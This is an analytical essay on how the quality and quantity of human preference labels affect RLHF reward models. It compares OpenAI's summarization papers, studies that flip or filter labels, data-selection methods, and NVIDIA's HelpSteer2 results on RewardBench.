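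### Agreement and results in 2020

In the paper's main comparison, contractors agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that contractors were more reliable than researchers. Both figures come from pairs of summaries written by a single model. The researchers chose these pairs because they had judged more of them than of any other kind. Over the whole training set, contractors and researchers agreed about 73% of the time.

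These percentages are far higher than those of 2019 partly because there were two options instead of four, so chance alone gives 50%. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, makes the two years easier to compare.

| Who is compared | 2019, Reddit | Corrected for chance | 2020, Reddit | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 | 73% | 0.46 |
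| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, which suggests the task had not become much easier. Agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 to 0.46, or from 0.28 if the main text of the 2019 paper is right. This is the best evidence in the two papers that closer supervision improved the labels. Some of the rise may have other causes, because the models wrote different summaries in the two years and the 2020 figures exclude comparisons where either person had no preference.

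Raters preferred the summaries of the policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. It was 70% for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters, or about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. Contractors rated this policy's summaries for overall quality on a seven-point scale and gave them the top score 45% of the time.

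Raters preferred the 2019 policy to human-written summaries on 96% of posts, a higher percentage than the 2020 policy's, but few people would call it the better summarizer. The two percentages come from different raters and different human-written summaries, so a higher one doesn't mean a better policy.

In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) raises a related objection to the later results. The contractors who judged the final policies had apparently also provided the labels used to train them, and a model trained on someone's preferences will tend to please that person. Researchers agreed with contractors on about 73% of the final comparisons, which makes it less likely that the policies had merely adapted to the contractors' quirks. But the researchers had trained the contractors, so the two groups were not independent judges.

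### What else changed between the two papers

Closer supervision was one change among many.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the policy | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| When raters worked | Continuously, during training | In large batches, between training runs |
| Question | Which of four summaries is best? | Which of two is better, and how confidently? |
| Starting point of the main policy | GPT-2, without practice on summaries | A model trained to imitate human-written summaries |
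| Human-written Reddit summaries | Any length | 24 to 48 tokens |
| Labels | 60,000 | 64,832 |

The model each policy started from may account for most of the drop in copying. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy that started, like the later ones, from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. It copied only 6% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, compared with 71% for the main policy. The labels for both came from the same pool of raters under the same instructions. Neither starting model copied much before this training (about 3% and 4% of sentences), so the raters' preference for copied text did not by itself determine how much a policy copied.

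One likely reason is that the training methods in both papers penalize a policy for moving away from its starting model. The penalty grows as a response becomes more probable than it was under the starting model. A model already trained to paraphrase probably has to move further before it copies everything.

Starting from a supervised model did not fix the problems with the labels, however. Raters preferred the copying policy to the paraphrasing one on 80% of posts. Only 11 of 30 summaries from the paraphrasing policy were free of unsupported statements. Better labels, larger models or both may have allowed the 2020 policies to paraphrase accurately.

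Stiennon and colleagues also found that larger reward models predicted the contractors' choices more accurately. Across models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a little more than three doublings, would add between 5 and 6 points with no change in the labels.

The length filter removed very short human-written summaries like the one about Emma. It improved the examples that the starting model imitated and made the human-written summaries harder to beat. Batch collection is hard to count as a separate change, because it was partly meant to give researchers time to check labels before using them.

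People who discussed the paper when it appeared disagreed about the cause of the gain. One commenter replying to nostalgebraist's post guessed that it came mainly from label quality and larger models. The writer Gwern, who had tried the 2019 method on music, was less sure about the role of labels. Gwern had supplied the preferences personally, so the rater's taste could not have differed from the researcher's, yet the method still worked poorly. Gwern suspected that the reward model had been too small to learn a subtle taste from the available labels.

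In its 2020 post, OpenAI attributes the improvement over its earlier work to larger models, more feedback data, monitoring of agreement and frequent feedback to contractors. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from the same team, most closely followed the 2020 procedure, again using trained raters, choices between two summaries and a model first trained by imitation. Because the team kept the whole procedure, the book summaries can't show which part of it mattered.

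Neither paper isolates the effect of label quality. To do that, OpenAI would have had to give the same pairs of summaries to raters under each system and train identical models on the two sets of labels.

The two papers are also poor evidence that a small dataset can beat a large one, because their datasets were nearly the same size. The earlier dataset was larger if counted in pairwise comparisons. Choosing the best of four summaries shows that it beats the other three, so 60,000 choices contain up to 180,000 comparisons. The papers do not test expertise either, because OpenAI's contractors were crowd annotators under unusually close supervision, who needed good results in the training exercise but no background in a subject.

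### More labels and weaker labels both helped

Two experiments in the 2020 paper bear more directly on the choice between quantity and quality, because the labeling process stayed the same. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy in predicting contractors' choices, for a total gain of a little over 3 points. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model came close to the accuracy of a single human rater.

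Even with carefully supervised labels, the reward model was still improving at 64,000 labels. Each additional 1.1 points of accuracy required doubling the number of labels. At these rates, matching the gain from a reward model twice as large would take about three times as many labels. The true benefit of more data was probably somewhat larger than measured, because the labels used for scoring also contained errors.

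In their filtering experiment, Stiennon and colleagues removed the labels they trusted least. They set a confidence threshold for each contractor, at which they expected the researchers to agree with the contractor's choice 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold improved the reward model less than labels above it, but removing them still made the model less accurate. Leaving out contractors who agreed less often with the researchers did not help either.

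These results count against the rule that fewer, cleaner labels are better. They don't show that quality is unimportant, because filtering also made the dataset smaller, and the loss of data may have outweighed a real gain in quality. Only a comparison between filtered and unfiltered sets of equal size could test this. Low confidence is also a poor sign of error in this task, since a contractor may be unsure because the two summaries are about equally good.

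OpenAI had already screened and trained its contractors and dismissed the worst, so the labels it removed were the weakest of a fairly good set. Removing the worst raters from the 2019 data might have helped more. But if nearly all the 2019 raters favored copied sentences, dropping those who disagreed most with their colleagues would have removed the few who didn't favor copying.

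## Experiments that remove or corrupt labels within one dataset

Researchers can isolate the effect of label errors by changing only a dataset's labels and keeping its prompts and responses. OpenAI's two summarization papers didn't do this, but several later papers have. Random errors reduce a reward model's accuracy less than one might expect. Removing doubtful labels helps in some studies and hurts in others, largely because filters often fail to separate wrong labels from hard comparisons.

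### Swapping labels at random

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. They used four public datasets: HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback, labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4; LMSYS, which contains votes by users of a chatbot comparison site; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. They report that the reward models' accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were swapped.

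| Reward model built on | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means falling to 66.5%, a modest loss. Keeping 78.9% means falling to about 55%, which removes three quarters of the model's lead over guessing. "Robust" describes the results on UltraFeedback and LMSYS much better than those on HH-RLHF.

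The small losses agree with the earlier calculation. When 30% of labels are flipped at random, 6.3 labels provide as much information as one correct label, so the effect is the same as halving the dataset a little more than two and a half times. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points per doubling, which implies a loss of about 3 points of accuracy. Random errors do little harm because they act like a reduction in dataset size, and a reward model's accuracy changes slowly with dataset size.

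Lost information may not explain the whole drop in accuracy on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of the dataset was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, and flipping 30% of the labels should leave up to 16% of their value. Yet with those labels flipped, the 7-billion-parameter base model kept only 78.9% of its full accuracy, possibly because it memorized wrong labels. The chat version did much better, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

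Corrupting labels lowers reward model performance more on difficult prompts. Shen and colleagues couldn't measure this, because most of their models did too poorly on RewardBench's difficult chat and reasoning questions to show any difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) started from a stronger reward model, which scored 84.3% on RewardBench. Replacing 25% of its training labels with random ones lowered the score to 80.4%, and replacing 50% lowered it to 75.7%, with larger losses on difficult chat and reasoning. A random label is right half the time, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly equivalent to flipping 25%.

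Training a policy directly on the labels seems riskier. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested DPO and a variant called SimPO, and measured how accurately the trained policies distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share of flipped labels rose, though it fell less with methods designed for noisy labels.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay level while the scores themselves get worse. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved much closer to 50%, though most stayed on the correct side of it.

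For UltraFeedback, flipping labels improved calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. The average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. The original model had been overconfident, and the noise lowered its confidence. Better calibration here does not indicate a better reward model, because a model that predicted 50% for every comparison would have a mismatch of zero and be useless.

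*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured how much the gap between reward scores shrinks on HH-RLHF when labels are swapped. A small reward model built on DeBERTa was still more than 61% accurate with 30% of labels swapped, but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses had already halved at 16%. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 33%. In the earlier Bradley-Terry calculation, it halved between these two rates, at about 20%.

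A developer can correct for uniformly smaller gaps by scaling the scores up. In the same experiment, however, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are half swapped contain no information about which response is better, yet the model still ranked responses partly by length. Scaling up the scores of a model trained on noisy labels would not fix this, because it also increases the preference for length.

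Random swapping also doesn't reproduce the errors shared by raters, which matter most in the OpenAI papers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* included one kind of systematic error, a shift in how the rating scale was used, and RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. But misusing a scale is a milder error than preferring the wrong response. None of these experiments shows that a reward model would still perform well if its raters all favored copied sentences or confident answers.

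### Labels that ten reward models reject

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to find labeling errors in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label.

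They then sorted the training pairs by preference strength, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

- Models trained on the lowest 20% did worse than guessing on held-out labels.
- Models trained on the next 20% were right about half the time.
- Models trained on any of the remaining tenths did well, though the tenth with the strongest preferences was not the best.

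Flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made those pairs useful for training. Some of the original labels are plainly wrong. For a prompt asking how to study for a test efficiently, the label preferred the response "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice. GPT-4 also disagreed with most of the labels that the ten models rejected. In groups of 500 held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4% in the group near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

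A model trained on rejected labels can do worse than guessing even if no rater made a mistake, so this result is weaker evidence of error than it seems. Suppose people honestly prefer a detailed answer to a short one in 75% of similar pairs. All ten reward models will learn to score detailed answers higher, and the 25% of labels that favor short answers will end up at the bottom of the ranking. A model trained only on those labels will learn to score short answers higher and will be wrong on 75% of held-out pairs.

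Flipping those minority labels would make the preference for detail look unanimous. The detailed answer would still rank first, so accuracy wouldn't suffer, but the Bradley-Terry gap would grow from 1.1 points toward infinity and overstate the preference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend under study persisted, with a slightly looser fit.

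GPT-4's judgments are only partly independent evidence of labeling errors, because GPT-4 and the ten reward models might share a preference, such as one for longer answers, that some of the human raters did not have.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on the method, and for HH-RLHF they range from about 25% to 39%. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with the dataset's crowd annotators about 63% of the time, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite as a reason to expect errors. If the researchers and annotators were equally accurate and erred independently, about 25% of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers were always right, 37% would be. The ten reward models rejected about 25% of the labels, and Cleanlab flagged 39%.

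Pan and colleagues also used Cleanlab in 2026, and estimated that 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.1% in UltraFeedback were noisy. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on it, and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues used reward models that score one response at a time, and converted GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback and the harm-severity ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF to "high" or "low".

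A classifier can often tell from a single response whether it is severely harmful, but not whether it beat an alternative that the classifier never sees. HH-RLHF's 321,600 samples are twice the number of pairs in its training set, which suggests that each response had its own label, "chosen" or "rejected". A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabeled. The gap between 1.4% and 39% may therefore reflect how predictable the labels are more than how careful the raters were.

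UltraFeedback's low figure also depends on how label errors are identified. Cleanlab flagged 6.1% of its pairs, but in *When Data is the Algorithm*, a separate reward model disagreed with the preference label on 20% to 30% of them, with similar rates on three other datasets. The reward model makes mistakes too, and many of the disputed pairs are probably close calls. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) states that more than 20% of labels in preference datasets may be noisy. That is plausible for some datasets, but it is not a measured error rate that developers can apply to their own data.

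### Training on pairs that raters agree about

When several people have labeled the same pair, researchers can also select data by how much the labelers agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the pairs in OpenAI's summarization dataset that more than one person had judged. Labelers split 11 to 11 on one of these pairs, while all 22 chose the same summary in another.

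One experiment trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one covered a balanced range of agreement, and one was selected at random. Each model was tested on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. The one trained on the balanced range learned fastest and was the most accurate, ahead of the model trained on high-agreement pairs.

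Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
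| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most readily when one summary is obviously bad, so a model trained only on such pairs can rely on superficial signs of quality. Coherence and relevance are subtler, and the model needed some harder pairs to learn them. This fits the results for high and low agreement. But the random and balanced sets had similar mixtures of agreement, as the paper acknowledges, and the models trained on them had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. Such a large difference between similar sets suggests that chance strongly affected models trained on 2,000 pairs.

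The four sets also contain different summaries, so the experiment tests how hard the pairs are as much as how accurate the labels are. Careful raters also split on close pairs, so the poor result for low-agreement pairs doesn't mean the raters were careless.

### Subsets that match the whole dataset

Several papers from 2025 report that a policy trained on a third or less of a dataset matches or beats one trained on all of it. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) chose pairs in which the preferred response was better by a wide margin, according to scores from a strong existing reward model and from a small policy trained on 2,000 pairs. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did nearly the reverse and chose prompts for which all the responses were good and similar in quality.

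The table gives the percentage of responses that an AI judge preferred to a reference response. The references and judging methods differ between rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and training method | Dataset | Who labeled it | Subset size | Random subset | Selected subset | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, DPO | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 10% | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
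| Lee and colleagues, DPO | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 33% | 13.5 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, SimPO | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 33% | 4.9 | 25.2 | 17.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, DPO | Preference-Dissection | People | 33% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Deng and colleagues, DPO | Reddit summaries | People | 2,000 pairs | 46.5 | 83.3 | 36.8 |
| Deng and colleagues, DPO | HH-RLHF | People | 2,000 pairs | 84.3 | 90.3 | 92.0 |

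These studies provide little evidence on whether careful human labels are better than cheap ones. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so the label errors in that dataset aren't human raters' errors. The human-labeled datasets showed one very large gain, one difference too small to matter and one slight loss. Every policy in the table also learned directly from the labels, without a reward model.

The large gain on Reddit summaries is suspicious, because even 2,000 randomly chosen pairs beat the full dataset, 46.5 to 36.8, and random selection doesn't filter out errors. Something else must have gone wrong in training on the full dataset, perhaps too many training steps for that method. The selected pairs still did far better than the random ones, so selection mattered, but the comparison with the full dataset exaggerates its benefit.

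Selecting data also brings in information from outside the dataset. Deng and colleagues used a reward model already trained on many other preference labels. Lee and colleagues scored responses by their similarity to answers from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. A developer without such resources can't expect the same result from 6,000 pairs. The outside information also doesn't always help. On HH-RLHF, the 2,000 pairs with the widest margins according to the existing reward model did slightly worse than a random 2,000 (82.3 against 84.3).

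It may seem strange that opposite selection rules can both work. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a partial explanation: the value of a pair depends on what the policy already knows. They rate each pair by

(gap between the responses according to a reward model) − (gap according to the policy being trained)

with both gaps counted as positive numbers. A pair rates highly when one response is clearly better and the policy can't yet tell. In their tests, the 40% of pairs with the highest ratings trained better policies than 40% chosen by either gap alone. The labels again came from a reward model.

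Counting both gaps as positive also guards against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favored the correct one by 5.5. The formula gives this pair a score of only 0.7. A rule that selected for the greatest disagreement would give it 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and choose it for training because of its wrong label.

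### Why filtering helps in some studies and hurts in others

How accurate the doubtful labels are, compared with the rest, makes a large difference. Suppose that all labels concern similar comparisons and count equally in training. Let s be a label's signal, the 1 − 2e of the earlier calculation. For n₁ ordinary labels and n₂ doubtful ones, the strength of the signal relative to random variation is proportional to

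(n₁s₁ + n₂s₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

Adding a small group of doubtful labels raises this figure only if their signal is more than half that of the others. If the ordinary labels are right 90% of the time, doubtful labels are worth keeping only if they are right more than 70% of the time. If they are right between 30% and 70% of the time, removing them is better. Below 30%, flipping them is best, because the flipped labels are right more than 70% of the time.

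This explains much of the disagreement between studies. The labels that Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped included some that GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the time, well within the range where flipping helps. OpenAI found that removing its contractors' less confident labels made the reward model worse, which is expected if those labels were still right more than about two thirds of the time. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, found that removing suspect labels worked better than flipping them, which is expected if the methods flagged many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

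The calculation treats all pairs as alike, but filters often remove particular kinds of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* combined five public datasets and kept only pairs with well-written prompts and a preferred response that a reward model also scored higher. A Llama policy trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2, against 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, but it scored lower on programming and on following instructions. The filter had removed too many of the pairs that teach those skills.

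The team then added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking or reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The average score rose to 56.0, and the policy now beat the one trained on TuluDPO at both programming and following instructions. The final set was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Filters built on large collections of other labels can process millions of pairs, as a later section describes, but they too can remove whole kinds of prompts along with the errors.

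The choice of test labels can also change which training method scores best. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested their reward models on the original human labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two agreed. On the original labels, ordinary training scored higher than the methods that corrected labels, but the corrected models were steadier on the other two test sets and did better overall. The researchers conclude that ordinary training had fitted the noise in the human labels. If the human labels are more trustworthy than GPT-4's, however, the same results could mean that the corrections erased real preferences.

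Applying the training set's filter to the test set favors the model trained on filtered data, because it removes the pairs on which the filter might have been wrong. But in an unfiltered test set, random label errors narrow the measured gap between two models, and systematic errors that also appear in the training labels raise the score of a model that has learned them.

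## HelpSteer2 against larger and older datasets

In 2024, NVIDIA trained the same language model separately on HelpSteer2 and on each of three larger datasets. The HelpSteer2 version scored 10 to 23 points higher than the others on RewardBench. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and label formats, which probably explains much of the gap. NVIDIA tested its filtering of annotator disagreements separately and found that it added at most 1.4 points.

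### How NVIDIA made the dataset

More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA added a few prompts for business tasks such as summarizing a document, and removed non-English prompts. About 29% of the prompts are conversations with several turns. For licensing reasons, NVIDIA kept only the user's side of these and had one of its own models generate the chatbot's earlier replies.

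The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources. Three generations of NVIDIA models, with 8 to 340 billion parameters, produced 86% of the responses. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, produced 8%, and people working for Scale AI wrote the remaining 6%.

Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A helpfulness score of 4 means the response does everything the prompt asked for in spirit, and 0 means it misses the point. Raters scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them score the two consistently.

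Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them. It then deleted a prompt if the three helpfulness scores kept for either response still differed by more than 2, which removed about 10% of the data. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts and 21,362 rated responses.

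### Where the high agreement comes from

Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after NVIDIA and Scale AI improved the process, and to 0.791 in the final dataset. At least part of the last rise came from deleting the items on which raters still disagreed.

Some of the earlier rise has the same cause. NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, for example on how to rate an answer to an unclear prompt, but it also removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the closest three ratings. If the first three raters give a response 0, 3 and 4, and two extra raters give it 1 and 4, NVIDIA keeps 3, 4 and 4. It drops the ratings from the two people who found the response nearly useless, and the response passes the final check as a case of near agreement.

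Direct comparisons of the same responses, which NVIDIA collected alongside the ratings, show how strong this effect can be (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). Kappa for the raw comparisons was 0.489. Keeping the closest three labels and deleting the widest disagreements raised it to 0.843, and deleting pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Nobody relabeled anything between these steps, so the whole rise came from selection.

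HelpSteer2's final kappa was measured on filtered data, so it is not comparable with figures for unfiltered data. Its initial weighted kappa of 0.465 is close to the 0.44 implied by agreement among OpenAI's summarization contractors, although weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the OpenAI figure does not.

Averaging several ratings, on the other hand, does make labels more reliable. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.465 and their errors are independent, the reliability of a three-person average is

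3 × 0.465 / (1 + 2 × 0.465) = 0.72

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects what raters have in common, including any shared bias.

Many of the disagreements reflected differing preferences or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), three of whom also co-wrote HelpSteer2, examined the individual ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of about 12,000 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers then read a sample of these pairs and classified the likely causes, often finding more than one per pair. Length played a part in 44% of the disagreements, formatting in 32%, and an unclear prompt in 22%. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in only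 24%.

These classifications are also judgments, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.58). Still, the classifications suggest that deleting examples on which raters disagree removes differences in taste as well as careless ratings.

Averaging also hides much of the disagreement that remains. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and tested it on new pairs of responses. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 points when they disagreed.

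### What the filtering was worth

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how filtering the direct comparisons affected their reward model. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the filtered labels and 92.7 when they put back the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreements. When they also used all the labels for each pair instead of the closest three, the score fell to 92.3. They conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset works better than a larger, noisier one.

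OpenAI's filtering had the opposite effect, probably because it removed labels that were still mostly right. NVIDIA removed pairs on which even the three closest labels were more than 2 points apart, on a scale from −3 to 3. Labels that far apart may well carry less than half the usual signal, and if so, removing them helps.

Filtering nearly doubled kappa but raised the RewardBench score by only 1.4 points. If filtering helped about as much in the original HelpSteer2, it explains only a small part of that dataset's lead over older ones.

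### Four datasets and one starting model

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, separately on each dataset. They started from the version without chatbot training.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
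| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| First HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

Open Assistant is a collection of conversations that volunteers around the world created and rated. The overall score leaves out Prior Sets, an optional fifth category.

HelpSteer2 was the smallest of the four datasets, but the size of the gap depends on the unit. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counts conversations, each ending in one labeled response. By this count, HH-RLHF has 337,700, Open Assistant 59,400, the first HelpSteer 37,120 and HelpSteer2 21,362. HH-RLHF's conversations come in pairs, and *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) lists 169,352 pairs, about 16 times as many as in HelpSteer2. These figures don't measure how much labeling people did, since several people rated each HelpSteer2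 response.

All four models did well on ordinary chat, where the HH-RLHF model did best. The HelpSteer2 model's lead over the Open Assistant model came almost entirely from difficult chat (21.1 points) and safety (16.8 points). Its largest leads over the HH-RLHF model were in difficult chat and reasoning, at about 25 points each.

On Prior Sets, the HelpSteer2 model scored lowest, with 66.5 against 68.8 for the HH-RLHF model. This category uses the test portions of older preference datasets, two of them from Anthropic, so the HH-RLHF model had an advantage. Wang and colleagues left the category out partly for that reason and partly because models often fail to reach 70% accuracy on these datasets even after training on them, which suggests errors in the labels.

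Both reasons for excluding Prior Sets are sound, but the HelpSteer2 paper left out the one category where its own dataset came last. The ranking would be the same if Prior Sets counted as a fifth equal category, with HelpSteer2 at 84.3, Open Assistant at 76.6, HH-RLHF at 72.9 and the first HelpSteer at 66.5.

HelpSteer2's advantage depends on the test. Models that differ by 23 points on the main benchmark are within 2.3 points of one another on Prior Sets, which uses older human labels. Noise in those labels would shrink the gaps, but random noise alone should not put the main benchmark's best model last.

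### Why careful labeling did not help the first HelpSteer

Careful labeling alone does not seem to explain HelpSteer2's score. The first HelpSteer was also carefully labeled, but the model trained on it scored 66.1, almost 8 points below the HH-RLHF model. NVIDIA made both HelpSteer datasets with the same vendor, the same five attributes and similar guidelines. For the first one, about 200 raters in the United States passed an English assessment, took a training course and completed a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. Pan and colleagues also estimated far less noise in the first HelpSteer than in HH-RLHF.

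The labeling did change between the two versions. In the first HelpSteer, only one person rated each response, and raters scored each response separately instead of scoring two in a row. More raters per response reduce random error, but random error is unlikely to explain a gap of 22.7 points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing half of all labels with random ones lowered a reward model's RewardBench score by 8.6 points. That experiment used a different model and dataset, but if its result applies here, the first HelpSteer's labels would have to be much noisier than half random to explain the gap.

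The model trained on the first HelpSteer scored 93.3 on ordinary chat, higher than the HelpSteer2 model, but did barely better than guessing on safety and reasoning. This pattern is also evidence against bad labels as the cause of its low scores, because a model trained on poor ratings should do badly on ordinary chat too.

The prompts and responses are a more likely explanation. The first HelpSteer focused on business tasks such as rewriting, summarizing and extracting information from a document. About half its prompts came from Scale AI's writers and the rest from templates. A single 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote all the responses, which averaged 497 characters. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from real users, and its responses came from many models and averaged 1,493 characters. Its helpfulness scores also varied more (a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.98), which gave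 the reward model larger differences to learn from.

HelpSteer2 did not target safety or reasoning, and Wang and colleagues describe its strong results in both areas as unexpected. They suggest that learning to judge facts helps a model judge mathematics, and that helpful responses tend to be safe. A wide range of prompts would make it easier for a model to learn such general standards.

With the individual ratings that Zhang and colleagues released, researchers could train one model on a single randomly chosen rating per HelpSteer2 response and another on NVIDIA's filtered averages. Both models would be trained on the same prompts and responses, so the difference in their scores would measure the value of the extra raters and the filtering.

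### What else separates HelpSteer2 from HH-RLHF

The comparison with HH-RLHF has similar problems. Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF labels mainly on responses from models with 52 billion parameters, two years before HelpSteer2 (Bai, Jones et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). By NVIDIA's count, the responses averaged 311 characters, about a fifth of HelpSteer2's average. Training mostly on short answers from weak chatbots gives a reward model few examples of good answers compared with excellent ones, the distinction that RewardBench's difficult chat category tests.

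Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer2's lead in that category to its focus on good and excellent responses. Their explanation concerns which responses raters saw, not how accurately they judged them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later faulted HH-RLHF and Open Assistant for weak response models and simple, similar prompts, as well as limited quality control.

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowd annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, while NVIDIA described what each score on each attribute meant and gave examples. These guidelines improve labeling by making labels match the researchers' intent, but they don't require more careful or more knowledgeable raters.

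Anthropic's harmlessness labels were further from what RewardBench tests. Raters tried to provoke a model into harmful behavior and, at each step, picked the more harmful of two responses to continue the conversation. Bai and colleagues warned that this method explores bad behavior thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. RewardBench's safety category tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a response that complies with an unsafe request. When both of the responses Anthropic's raters saw were harmful, even a label that followed the instructions perfectly would teach a reward model little about refusals.

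The earlier experiments suggest that HH-RLHF's labels contain errors. But the 14.9-point gap also reflects older responses, different prompts and different instructions, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the label errors.

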